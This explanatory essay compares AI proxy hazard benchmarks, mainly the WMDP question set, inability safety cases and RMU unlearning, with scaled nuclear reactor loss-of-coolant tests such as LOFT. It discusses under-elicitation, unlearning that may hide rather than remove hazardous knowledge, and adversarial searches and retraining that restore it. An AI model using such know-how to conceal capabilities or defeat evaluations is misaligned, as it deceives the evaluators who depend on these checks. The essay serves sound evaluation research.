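# Proxy Hazard Benchmarks and Scaling Distortion in Nuclear Testing

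## Testing a stand-in when the real thing cannot be tested

A proxy hazard benchmark is a standard test that uses publishable questions or tasks to estimate whether an AI system has a dangerous ability, such as giving effective help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The dangerous ability is the target capability, and whatever evaluators test in its place is a proxy. They need proxies because nobody may build a weapon to find out how much a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) helps. Similarly, nuclear engineers have to know whether a power reactor's emergency cooling would work after a main pipe broke, but nobody breaks the main pipe of a working reactor to find out. Instead, they build a smaller copy of the plant, or a copy of one part of it, and reproduce the accident there.

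In both fields, people measure one thing in order to make a claim about another. Nuclear engineers do this with a method called scaling analysis. They use the equations of the full-size plant to derive what a test facility must reproduce for its results to apply, then estimate how far the facility falls short. No published work appears to apply this method to hazard benchmarks, so the comparison is untried. It also calls for caution, because engineers can write down the conservation laws that a reactor obeys, but nobody has equations of that kind for a language model. Still, both fields rely on the same form of inference, and it goes wrong in several of the same ways.

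### Benchmarks, safety cases and inability arguments

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, so that evaluators can compare systems and repeat the comparison later. The best-known benchmark for weapons-related knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. A score on such a test does not support a conclusion about safety without further argument.

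That argument usually takes the form of a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. AI developers are borrowing the practice from industries such as aviation, railways and nuclear energy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could use into four categories. An inability argument is that the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it cannot do so given the monitoring and restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not. A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

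Inability is the simplest of these, and in 2024 Goemans and colleagues judged that developers mostly relied on it, whether they said so or not. It is also a strong claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". A chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request does not establish this, because a determined user may get round the refusal. Clymer and colleagues want the claim to hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model for anyone to download.

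Developers can also try to make a model incapable of something. Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. A developer might try to erase what a model knows about developing biological weapons, then keep checking that the model has not relearned it. Data filtering means leaving chosen material, such as certain technical papers, out of the training data so that the model never learns the knowledge. In either case, the developer then has to show that the knowledge is missing, and the evidence is usually a low score on some proxy.

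Clymer and colleagues set out how an inability argument runs. A red team, meaning people who play the part of attackers, lists strategies by which someone could use the system to do serious harm. For each strategy the team designs a proxy task, chosen so that a system which fails the task could not carry out the strategy. Then the evaluators try hard to make the system succeed, among other things by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of people doing the task. If it still fails, the developer has three more things to defend:

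- that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has;
- that the system will go on failing for as long as it is in use;
- that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be.

In their example for biological weapons, a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy is whether the system can answer more than 50% of a set of related questions correctly. This is very different from the event itself, in which a person would have to act on the answers.

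Goemans and colleagues base the pass mark on human performance in an example from computer security. They ask whether the AI system lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant proves success by finding a string of characters hidden in the target computer. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. Uplift is the difference the AI system makes over such ordinary tools, and it is hard to estimate from a score without a human baseline.

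### Reactor accidents and scaled tests

A water-cooled power reactor holds its fuel in thin metal tubes, called cladding, and pumps water past them to carry off the heat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)*, defines a loss-of-coolant accident as one in which a breach lets water escape faster than the plant can replace it. The core could then heat up and melt the cladding, which would release a large amount of radioactivity. This danger remains after the chain reaction stops because the fuel keeps giving off heat. The NRC's *Emergency core cooling systems (ECCS)* lists the pumps, valves, heat exchangers, tanks and piping that are designed to remove this heat when normal cooling fails.

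Engineers call the result that decides safety the figure of merit, and here it is often the peak temperature of the cladding. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets a ceiling of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) on the *calculated* temperature. The regulation defines loss-of-coolant accidents as "hypothetical", and an operator has to show a computed result, usually from a system code, a computer program that simulates the whole reactor.

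Such a program needs to be checked against measurements, but real reactor accidents do not supply them. *Scaling in nuclear reactor system thermal-hydraulics* attributes the whole scaling problem to this lack of data. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes in *A state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics* (2017) that experiments in scaled facilities are inevitable. It divides the experiments most relevant here into two types.

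A separate-effect test isolates one process or component, such as how rising steam holds back emergency water flowing down to the core. Engineers can often run it at full size or at the real plant's pressures and temperatures, and in many cases they can apply the data directly to the plant. An integral-effect test simulates an entire accident in a copy of the entire system. It captures how the parts interact, but the copy has to be small, and engineers cannot shrink everything in proportion. The remaining differences between the plant and the test facility are called scaling distortions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that engineers do not consider integral results directly applicable at full scale because of these distortions. They use the results mostly to understand accidents and to check system codes.

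The LOFT (Loss of Fluid Test) facility in Idaho shows how close a stand-in can come to the real thing. It was a working 50-megawatt (thermal) nuclear reactor, built for simulated pipe breaks, with a core half the standard height. The OECD LOFT Project (1990) put its power and volume at one-fiftieth of full scale. American planners conceived it in 1962 as a single experiment in which a small reactor would lose its coolant and melt. By the time it opened in 1976, commercial plants had grown much larger and carried emergency cooling, so its new aim was to supply data for licensing calculations and give some assurance that nobody had overlooked an unexpected effect. The NRC ran 36 experiments there, and an international project ran eight more. In 1980, the facility cost about $50 million a year to operate.

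### The inference in three parts

An argument from a stand-in needs a result on the stand-in, a claim about the target, and a premise that links them.

| | Language model | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the stand-in | The system scores low on a set of questions | The cladding in the test facility stays below a certain temperature |
| Claim about the target | The system cannot give effective help with a weapon | The cladding in the full-size plant would stay below its limit |
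| Linking premise | A system able to give such help would have scored higher | The processes that set the temperature act in the facility as they would in the plant |

Goemans and colleagues call this move substitution, in which a developer replaces a claim about one object with a claim about a similar one. They add a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real situation, and this side-claim needs its own evidence. They suggest expert judgement, experiments with human participants, and checks on how well people can predict a system's results under new conditions. Such evidence is less exact than a test score, so a developer can report accuracy to a decimal place and still have only a few experts' opinions to support the claim that the test represents the real situation.

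The LOFT reactor tests gave sound results, but it was doubtful how well they applied to commercial plants. Between 1978 and 1981, the operators ran three tests with nuclear heating that simulated very large pipe breaks. Emergency cooling kept the cladding temperature under control, and the peaks were much lower than those in licensing calculations. However, instruments showed that water had rewetted the hot cladding early in the accident, which lowered the peak markedly. According to the OECD LOFT Project, this early rewetting seemed likely to matter much less in the full-size core of a commercial plant, so some of the reduction in peak temperature probably would not have carried over. British participants then proposed a further large-break test, which took place on 3 February 1984. To keep the early rewetting small, the operators stopped the coolant pumps early, disconnected the flywheels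 that would have kept them turning, and supplied only minimum emergency cooling. This was a good way to improve the stand-in because it targeted the effect that made the earlier results doubtful as a guide to a commercial plant.

With language models, the test result itself can also be wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaws. Another team put the same model inside better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Evaluators call the first outcome under-elicitation, meaning that the test failed to bring out an ability the model had. Nuclear engineers have to worry about faulty instruments, but the temperature of a metal tube does not depend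 on the tester's skill.

### Raising an alarm and claiming inability

Evaluators take a high proxy score as grounds for alarm and a low one as grounds for saying that the system lacks the target capability. These two inferences depend on different premises about how the proxy relates to that capability.

Suppose a landowner wants to know whether a man could get across a river 100 metres wide, but can test him only in a swimming pool. If the man swims 400 metres, the landowner should assume that he can cross, since it would be foolish to count on the current to stop him. If the man gives up before 400 metres, the landowner learns almost nothing, because the river is only 100 metres wide. If the landowner shortens the test to 50 metres and the man fails again, this shows that the man cannot swim across, but there may be a bridge. To conclude that the man cannot cross, the landowner needs a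 test that is no harder than the crossing and covers every way of making it.

Let P stand for passing the proxy and T for having the target capability. An alarm relies on P → T, or at least on P making T likely. An inability claim relies on not-P → not-T, which is equivalent to T → P, meaning that any system with the target capability would pass the proxy. The two conditionals are converses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Clymer et al. and Goemans et al. both include the second, more demanding condition in their definitions of an adequate proxy. But Goemans et al. also describe proxy tasks as those on which performance is *correlated* with the high-level capability, which is a weaker condition. Scores could correlate closely with the target capability across a hundred systems even if one dangerous system failed the test.

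For the condition on difficulty, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which means also testing easier versions of the task to see how far down the system keeps failing. Failing even a much simplified version is stronger evidence that a system cannot do the real task than narrowly missing the pass mark. For the condition on omitted routes, Goemans and colleagues recommend concentrating on the easiest ways of doing harm, since a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This shortens the list of routes, but somebody still has to know which are the easiest. Goemans and colleagues concede that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, and they rely on monitoring after release for wholly new kinds of attack. Barnett and Thiergart add that an AI system's abilities may be distributed very differently from a person's, which would make human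 intuitions about what is easy a poor guide.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and hold that evaluations can set only lower bounds on capability, because a system that fails a test might always pass with better prompting, tools or training. They are right that failure cannot prove inability, but their claim seems too strong if it means that failure is not evidence of inability, at least for weak systems. Clymer and colleagues cite GPT-2, an early language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to disagree. The dispute matters more as systems get closer to having dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as a poor basis for inability arguments about very powerful systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities.

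A test can also raise a false alarm, since a system may answer textbook questions well and still be of little practical use to an attacker. A false finding of inability is the worse error because it can put a dangerous system into general use, whereas a false alarm leads to unneeded safeguards. Goemans and colleagues note that incentives favor the worse error, since evaluators under commercial pressure may be inclined to pick tasks that the system does badly.

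In a reactor test the reassuring result is a cool core, so the condition on difficulty is reversed and the facility must be no gentler than the plant. Early rewetting made LOFT gentler. The condition on omitted routes still applies, and LOFT provides an example of that too. Its first nuclear tests concentrated on the largest possible pipe break, the accident engineers designed against at the time. In 1979 Three Mile Island lost coolant in a different kind of accident, and attention moved to small breaks, which engineers understood much less well and in which operators' actions could strongly affect the outcome. As a direct result, LOFT's managers changed the programme and ran 25 further tests on small breaks, other disturbances and combinations of failures.

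## How the WMDP question set was built and checked

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced WMDP in *The WMDP Benchmark* in March 2024 because they wanted a test that any researcher could run. Governments and AI companies were already testing language models for weapons-related abilities, but their tests were private and covered only a few specific routes to misuse. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP, which covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Evaluators can use it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a language model has, and developers of unlearning methods can use it to check whether they have removed that knowledge.

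### From threat models to questions

The work began with threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. In cybersecurity, the attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), finds a weakness and prepares a way to use it (weaponization), breaks in (exploitation), and keeps control of the machine without alerting anyone (post-exploitation). In chemistry, the steps are obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, covert transport and use of the weapon. The biology questions mostly test knowledge of how to develop biological weapons or acquire them with existing resources. They also cover some tacit knowledge that scientists normally pick up in the lab, such as how to work out why an experiment failed.

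A common objection is that a test of knowledge measures the wrong thing, because an attacker's real difficulty is getting equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to arrange, that some knowledge helps people get round shortages of equipment, and that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected harm even if the other obstacles remain. These are fair reasons to test for knowledge, but the objection still applies when a developer makes an inability argument. If materials and equipment are the main obstacle, a language model could help an attacker with planning and logistics, and a model good at those might still do badly on questions about virology.

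Experts wrote the questions, each with four answer choices and one correct answer. A program can grade them without human judgment, and a model that guesses will score about 25%. But the format only tests whether a model can recognize a right answer, which is a different task from producing one and very different from guiding somebody through months of practical work.

The experts wrote many more questions about some stages of an attack than others. Of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in the revised set, about 1,240 concern weaponization and only 20 concern reconnaissance. Li and colleagues concentrated on weaponization because AI could help people with much less skill do it. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 19 concern purification. A chemical attacker has to complete every essential step, so an evaluator would like to know how a language model does on each one, but 19 questions are too few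 to measure this precisely. If a model got half of them right, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repetitions) would extend about 22 percentage points either way. Evaluators usually report one average per subject, so each stage counts in proportion to its number of questions.

### Green, yellow and red knowledge

Nobody should publish the questions that would measure the target capability most directly, because a detailed question about making a weapon, with the right answer marked, teaches part of how to make one. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three hazard levels. Green knowledge is general and harmless, and a language model should keep it. Red knowledge is especially dangerous and could directly help someone cause mass harm. Yellow knowledge lies between the two, and the published questions test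 it. Li and colleagues aim to measure and reduce red knowledge by measuring and removing yellow knowledge, with as little damage as possible to green.

This plan depends on how yellow knowledge relates to red knowledge. The paper describes yellow knowledge as a precursor, neighbour or component of red. Some of these relations support an inability argument better than others.

A precursor is something that comes earlier on the path to a dangerous result. For example, published research on potential pandemic pathogens comes before the development of a new one. An inability argument works only if the precursor is indispensable, so that anyone who lacks it also lacks what builds on it. This reasoning fits human students better than language models. A student who has not learned algebra will not get far in calculus, but a language model may have memorized parts of an advanced document and still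 do badly on the elementary material around it. An attacker with a biology degree would not need the model for the elementary material.

A working cyberweapon combines several components, and knowledge of one is not enough to build it. An attack fails without an essential component, so a model that lacks one cannot supply the whole attack. The model could still supply the rest, and the attacker may find the missing component with a search engine or get it from another model.

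A neighbour belongs to the same topic as the red knowledge but falls just short of the line the experts drew. In chemistry, a single topic such as synthesis can include both harmless and highly sensitive questions, so the experts wrote questions close to the boundary. Of the three relations, this one gives the weakest support for using yellow questions as a proxy for red knowledge. Two facts on the same subject need not depend on each other, so a language model could answer questions about the red one but not about its yellow neighbour. At most, one can expect a correlation, because a model trained on a lot of chemistry would probably do better on both.

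After the consortium wrote the questions, experts flagged any they judged too dangerous, and the team excluded those immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped the team assess whether publication complied with US export controls. The screening was prudent, but it made the set a less direct measure because it removed the questions closest to the target capability. Li and colleagues later used the rejected biology questions to test the benchmark.

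### Two versions of the set and two unlearning methods

Published accounts of WMDP give different sizes because there is more than one version. The first, from March 2024, had 4,157 questions, and the paper presented it with an unlearning method called CUT. The revised set has 3,668 questions (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry), and the method is now Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Chemistry lost only four questions, so nearly all of the 489-question reduction came from biology and cybersecurity. Later researchers use the smaller set. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, lists the same three counts, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still scores unlearning by accuracy on WMDP questions.

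RMU is a simplified version of an earlier method called CUT. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation. Both methods train the model further to disrupt its activations on hazardous text while leaving those on ordinary text unchanged. CUT pushed the activations in a direction meant to make them resemble those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues analysed CUT and found that it worked because it made the activations much larger, which later layers have trouble processing, and not because of the direction it used. RMU pushes the activations in a random direction instead, with the same target size, and performs as well as CUT.

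In RMU, training minimizes a sum of two terms:

L = average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(t) is the activation at the same layer in an untouched copy. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how large the activations should become, and α sets how much weight preserving ordinary behaviour gets. The first term is small when hazardous text produces the meaningless activation c·u, and the second is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as in the untouched copy. Training changes only three layers.

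The hazardous biology text came from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including papers the experts had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, the team collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The team had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as ordinary text, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the hazardous text, because similar text tended to restore the model's unwanted knowledge.

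The change from CUT to RMU affects what a low score means. If CUT had really made a model think like a novice, a low score afterwards would have been evidence of missing knowledge. RMU instead disrupts how the model processes a certain kind of text, and the facts may remain in the layers that training did not change. Li and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

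### Scores before and after unlearning

All figures are percentages of correct answers, before and after unlearning. With the first version of the set and CUT, the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. The score of Yi-34B, a larger model, fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. The revised results, for RMU, are similar. The last column of the table measures how much general knowledge the models kept, using scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

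| Language model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. Chemistry scores barely changed after the models unlearned biology and cybersecurity (Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% before and after), so the unlearning did not simply make the models worse at four-choice questions in general.

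After unlearning, the biology scores are close to chance but still above it. On 1,273 questions, a model that guessed every time would nearly always score between about 22.6% and 27.4%. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4a − 1)/3. By this formula, Zephyr-7B went from knowing about 52% of the biology answers to about 8%, and Mixtral from about 66% to 12%. These figures are rough because a model can also beat chance by ruling out implausible options. By the same formula, Zephyr-7B knew only about 25% of the cybersecurity answers before unlearning, so there was much less to remove.

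A language model can also average near 25% and still know a good deal about one area. The biology questions fall into six categories, the smallest with 135 questions. A model that answered all of those correctly and guessed on everything else would score about 33% overall, slightly less than Mixtral did after unlearning. Nothing suggests that Mixtral's remaining knowledge was concentrated in this way. Still, a developer who wants to claim that a model can't help an attacker should report scores by category, since the attacker might need help with only one part of the work.

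RMU also removed knowledge that it was supposed to leave alone. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, no better than guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. College biology dropped much less, from 68.1% to 63.2%. These losses make the model less useful in a medical school, but they mildly support a safety claim, since a method crude enough to disrupt all of virology has probably disrupted the hazardous part too.

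### The 122 held-back questions

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from the set because they contained sensitive information, and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on this test was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This is the paper's most direct evidence for the step from yellow knowledge to red, but the small number of questions limits its precision. If a language model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. At 65% accuracy on 122 questions, that is 8.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 74%. The public set is ten times larger and adds little uncertainty, so the difference between the two sets is uncertain by about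 nine points. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the formula treats the questions as independent and several may come from the same research paper.

Even with an error of nine points, the check gives good evidence that unlearning also disrupted Zephyr-7B's answers to the sensitive questions. The model's accuracy on the public biology questions fell by more than 30 points, and its accuracy on the private questions stayed close to its accuracy on the public ones. That drop is far too large to be an accident of sampling. The check is much less useful for showing that little knowledge was left. If the unlearned model scored 30% on the private set, its true accuracy could be as high as 38%, which by the formula above would mean that it knew about one in six of the answers. Even that small remainder could matter, because experts considered these questions too dangerous to publish.

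The paper presents the check as a test of whether scores on WMDP correlate with scores on the private questions. But measuring one language model before and after unlearning gives only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. To estimate a correlation, researchers would have to run many different kinds of models on both sets. The most informative would be models with unusual training, such as one trained on a lot of specialist literature and little else, because their scores on the two sets might diverge.

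A larger private set would narrow the intervals but leave a more basic limitation. The public and private questions share a format, writers and a pool of sources, and differ mainly in how sensitive their content is. Comparing scores on the two sets therefore helps show whether removing sensitive items distorted the test, but not whether answering four-choice questions is a good proxy for helping a person carry out a complicated task. Similarly, an examiner might check a written driving test by adding 122 questions about motorways. If candidates did equally well on them, the examiner would learn that the new questions were about as hard as the others, but would still not know whether people who pass can drive.

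The shared sources may also have made the unlearning result look better than it was. The hazardous text used in RMU training included the papers from which the experts wrote the biology questions. If it also included the papers behind the 122 private questions, then RMU was trained directly on their source material, and its success on those questions is weaker evidence that it removes dangerous knowledge from other sources.

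It is also possible that the private questions were not much more dangerous than the public ones. Experts had good reason to be cautious, and one flag was enough to exclude a question. We would expect similar scores if yellow knowledge is a good substitute for red, but also if many of the excluded questions were nearly yellow. Hazard ratings for the 122 questions, by experts who had not flagged them, would help decide between these explanations.

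No such check exists for chemistry or cybersecurity. A check matters most for chemistry because its questions rest mainly on the neighbour relation, which gives no reason beyond correlation to expect agreement. The chemistry questions went through the same double checking as the biology ones, so any that the experts rejected could have served as a private set. For cybersecurity, *SHRED* (2026) found that at least one longer word from the correct answer appeared in the text meant for unlearning for only 46.1% of the questions, compared with 92.9% in biology, and many of the matches were coincidental. A fall in the cybersecurity score therefore cannot be explained only by the model forgetting what those documents contained.

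### What follows from a high or a low score

Li and colleagues claim that a language model with a low score on WMDP likely lacks hazardous knowledge, but that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous. These two claims need separate support.

The claim about high scores is well founded. The published questions deliberately exclude the most dangerous material. Many biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may recall a sentence without understanding it. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology in the revised results, but that score alone does not show how much it would have helped an untrained person in a laboratory. The paper also notes that multiple-choice questions test only whether a model retains knowledge, not whether it would pass that knowledge on in a useful form at the right time. Later users sometimes overlook this. *ICCU*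 describes WMDP as a measure of whether developers can prevent a model from disclosing dangerous information, but the questions do not test what a model discloses in conversation.

Whether a low score means a model lacks hazardous knowledge depends on why it scored low. If a small model has had no special treatment and scores barely above chance on 1,273 biology questions, it very probably knows little about the subject. It is unlikely to have mastered the red material while missing nearly everything around it.

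An unlearned model, by contrast, may score near 25% either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has the knowledge but can't process the question. Li and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal activations. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where it did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially. The result rules out the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model computes the answer but doesn't output it. However, RMU deliberately scrambles the activations on such questions from an early layer onwards, so a probe might well find nothing even if later layers still stored the facts.

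Two further tests in the paper gave conflicting evidence about whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. An automated search for text that would make the model answer anyway succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B and failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. This is encouraging, but the team tried only one question each from biology and cybersecurity. When they retrained an unlearned model on the hazardous cybersecurity text, its score recovered. That result is also hard to interpret, because the model might have been learning the material afresh. Later experiments on unlearned models have added to doubts that the knowledge was gone.

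If a company keeps the model on its own computers and applies unlearning just before offering it to the public, a developer could reasonably argue that it makes no difference whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible, so long as users cannot reach it. Li and colleagues had this situation in mind. They exclude later retraining by an attacker from their threat model, and they say that anyone who can download a model could easily put the knowledge back. Clymer and colleagues want an inability claim to hold even for a published model. By that standard, a low WMDP score after RMU does not establish inability and fits better into a control argument.

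The two uses of the benchmark also interfere with each other. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, but researchers tune and compare unlearning methods partly by how far the WMDP score falls. A method can lower the score by removing hazardous knowledge, or by disrupting a model's answers to short, four-choice questions on the right topics. The more heavily researchers select for low scores, the less they can infer from a low score about anything else. Li and colleagues warn that using only WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", which is hard to reconcile with their confident claim about low scores.

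## How engineers design a reduced-scale reactor test

The WMDP consortium checked its proxy benchmark only after writing it, but designers of reactor tests do much of this checking before they build anything. A leaking water tank shows why no small facility reproduces every feature of the full-size plant.

### A draining tank at quarter size

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives the example of a full tank draining through a hole in the bottom. If an engineer copies the tank with every length reduced to a quarter, the hole has 1/16 of the original area and the tank holds 1/64 of the original volume. Water leaves at a speed v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth of water above the hole, so a quarter of the depth gives half the speed. Water first leaves a tank 4 metres deep at about 8.9 metres per second, and the copy at about 4.4.

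The flow rate is the area of the hole times the speed of the water, so the copy's flow rate is 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32 of the original's. The copy holds 1/64 of the water and loses it at 1/32 of the rate, so it empties in half the time.

An engineer who needs the right timing can make the hole smaller. A hole with 1/32 of the original area lets out 1/64 of the original flow, and the two tanks then take the same time to empty. But the water still leaves at half speed, because its speed depends on the depth and not on the hole. To restore the speed as well, the engineer could keep the original depth and reduce both the floor area and the hole area to 1/64 of their original size. The water then leaves at the right speed and the tank empties in the right time, but the tank is eight times too thin for its height, so any swirling or sideways movement of the water will be different. The engineer has to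 decide which features matter for the question and give up some of the others.

### Linear, power-to-volume and three-level scaling

Nearly all facilities that copy a reactor's cooling circuit use electrical heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling methodologies and similarity analysis for thermal hydraulics test facility development*, name LOFT as the notable exception. Electrical heaters let designers choose the heating power as well as the height and width, and they can use several standard methods to set all three together.

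The table compares three scaling methods for a facility with 1/64 of the plant's volume and the same coolant at the same pressure and temperature. Each entry is the facility's value divided by the plant's, calculated from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's general formulas. Three-level scaling lets designers choose height and width separately, and here both are a quarter of the plant's.

| | Linear | Power-to-volume | Three-level |
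|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Width | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Coolant speed | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Duration of events | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Heating power | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| Power per unit of volume | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Strength of gravity needed | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Linear scaling, which dates from the late 1960s, shrinks every dimension of the plant by the same factor. In a quarter-scale facility, the coolant travels a quarter of the distance at the same speed as in the plant, so everything happens four times as fast and the heaters must supply four times as much power to each litre. The equations for plant and facility match only if gravity is also four times as strong, but the test runs under ordinary gravity. This mismatch has little effect in the first moments after a large pipe break, when pressure drives the water out, but a large effect later, when emergency water has to refill the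 core under its own weight. The exceptions to the scaling are parts that are already small, such as fuel rods, which designers cannot usefully shrink. They keep the rods at full thickness and install 1/16 as many.

Power-to-volume scaling became popular in the 1970s, when engineers testing emergency cooling wanted above all to get the power, flow distribution and timing right. They kept the full height and reduced the power in the same proportion as the volume, as in the tall, thin tank. Each litre of coolant then receives the same heating as in the plant and falls the same distance in the same time. This makes the results easy to read, since an event 40 seconds into the test corresponds to an event 40 seconds into the accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists LOFT and Semiscale, both in Idaho, and the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) in Japan among the facilities that used this method.

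A facility that keeps the plant's full height at a much smaller volume must be very slender. At 1/64 of the volume, each litre of water touches eight times as much wall as in the plant. Hot metal therefore passes too much heat to the water early in a simulated accident, and the facility loses too much heat to the room. Flow in the narrow passages also becomes nearly one-dimensional. In a real reactor vessel, water can pour down one side while steam rises on the other, but a thin pipe is too narrow for this. Semiscale is a well-known example of a facility with these problems.

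Three-level scaling, which Mamoru Ishii and a colleague published in 1983, allows a shorter and wider facility. Ishii wanted to preserve natural circulation, in which coolant moves without pumps because hot water is lighter than cold. Its behaviour depends largely on the Richardson number, which compares buoyancy with the momentum of the moving water:

Ri = gβΔT·L / u²

Here β is the fraction by which water expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference across the core, L is a height and u is the speed of the water. The Richardson number is a dimensionless group, a ratio without units that compares the strengths of two physical processes. Two circuits with the same value have the same balance between buoyancy and momentum, whatever their size. With the same water and the same temperature difference, a circuit a quarter as tall needs a quarter of u², and so half the speed. The water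 then covers a quarter of the distance in half the time. It therefore spends half as long in the core, and the heaters have to supply twice the power per litre to warm it by the same amount.

The first of Ishii's three levels is this analysis of the whole circuit, which also includes groups for friction and heat transfer. At the second level, engineers match the flows between components and out through the break, so that the facility loses pressure in the same pattern as the plant. At the third, they examine important local processes. If one of these needs a different ratio from the circuit as a whole, they use the ratio the local process needs.

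Purdue University used the method for PUMA, a quarter-height copy of a planned boiling-water reactor, and could run a 16-hour accident in eight hours. The faster pace is convenient for studying slow, long-term cooling, but much less so for a large pipe break, where valves and heaters would have to respond to events that are already very fast. Shortening the circuit also does not double the rates at which steam forms and condenses. The time scale depends on both height and power while the coolant is all liquid, but only on height once it is a mixture of water and steam, so a single time scale may not fit an accident that involves both conditions. Reduced-height facilities are commonly between a quarter and a half of full height, and there is no agreed minimum.

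Researchers have compared some of these choices with full-size data. In one type of Korean reactor, emergency water enters the vessel directly and falls through the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap around the core. Steam can sweep some of the water sideways and out through the break before it reaches the core. In 2004, Yun and colleagues proposed keeping the vessel's proportions and reducing the speed in proportion to the square root of the length, which gives the same ratios as the last column of the table. They compared small tests with results from the full-size Upper Plenum Test Facility in Germany. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the small tests reproduced the share of water lost and the width over which it spread. Linear and power-to-volume scaling both led to too much loss, because linear scaling misrepresented gravity and power-to-volume scaling misrepresented the flow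 of steam around the ring. This supports the square-root rule for that process, but not for a whole accident.

Designers must also choose a pressure. High pressure makes a facility expensive, but the properties of steam and water change with pressure, so most facilities that model a whole reactor run at the plant's own pressure. The German PKL facility operates at up to 5 megapascals and mainly covers the later parts of accidents, after the plant's pressure has fallen to that level. A Taiwanese facility simulated a high-pressure plant at only 2.1 megapascals. Its designers could not preserve the coolant's density, so they matched the heating power per kilogram of coolant instead of per litre.

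### How Hierarchical Two-Tiered Scaling works

With linear and power-to-volume scaling, engineers set the main ratios before asking which processes decide the outcome of a particular accident. Novak Zuber, a specialist in the behaviour of water and steam in reactors, developed Hierarchical Two-Tiered Scaling (H2TS), which starts with that question. The NRC issued it in 1991. Its two tiers, a top-down analysis of the whole system and a bottom-up analysis of individual processes, are the last two of its four stages.

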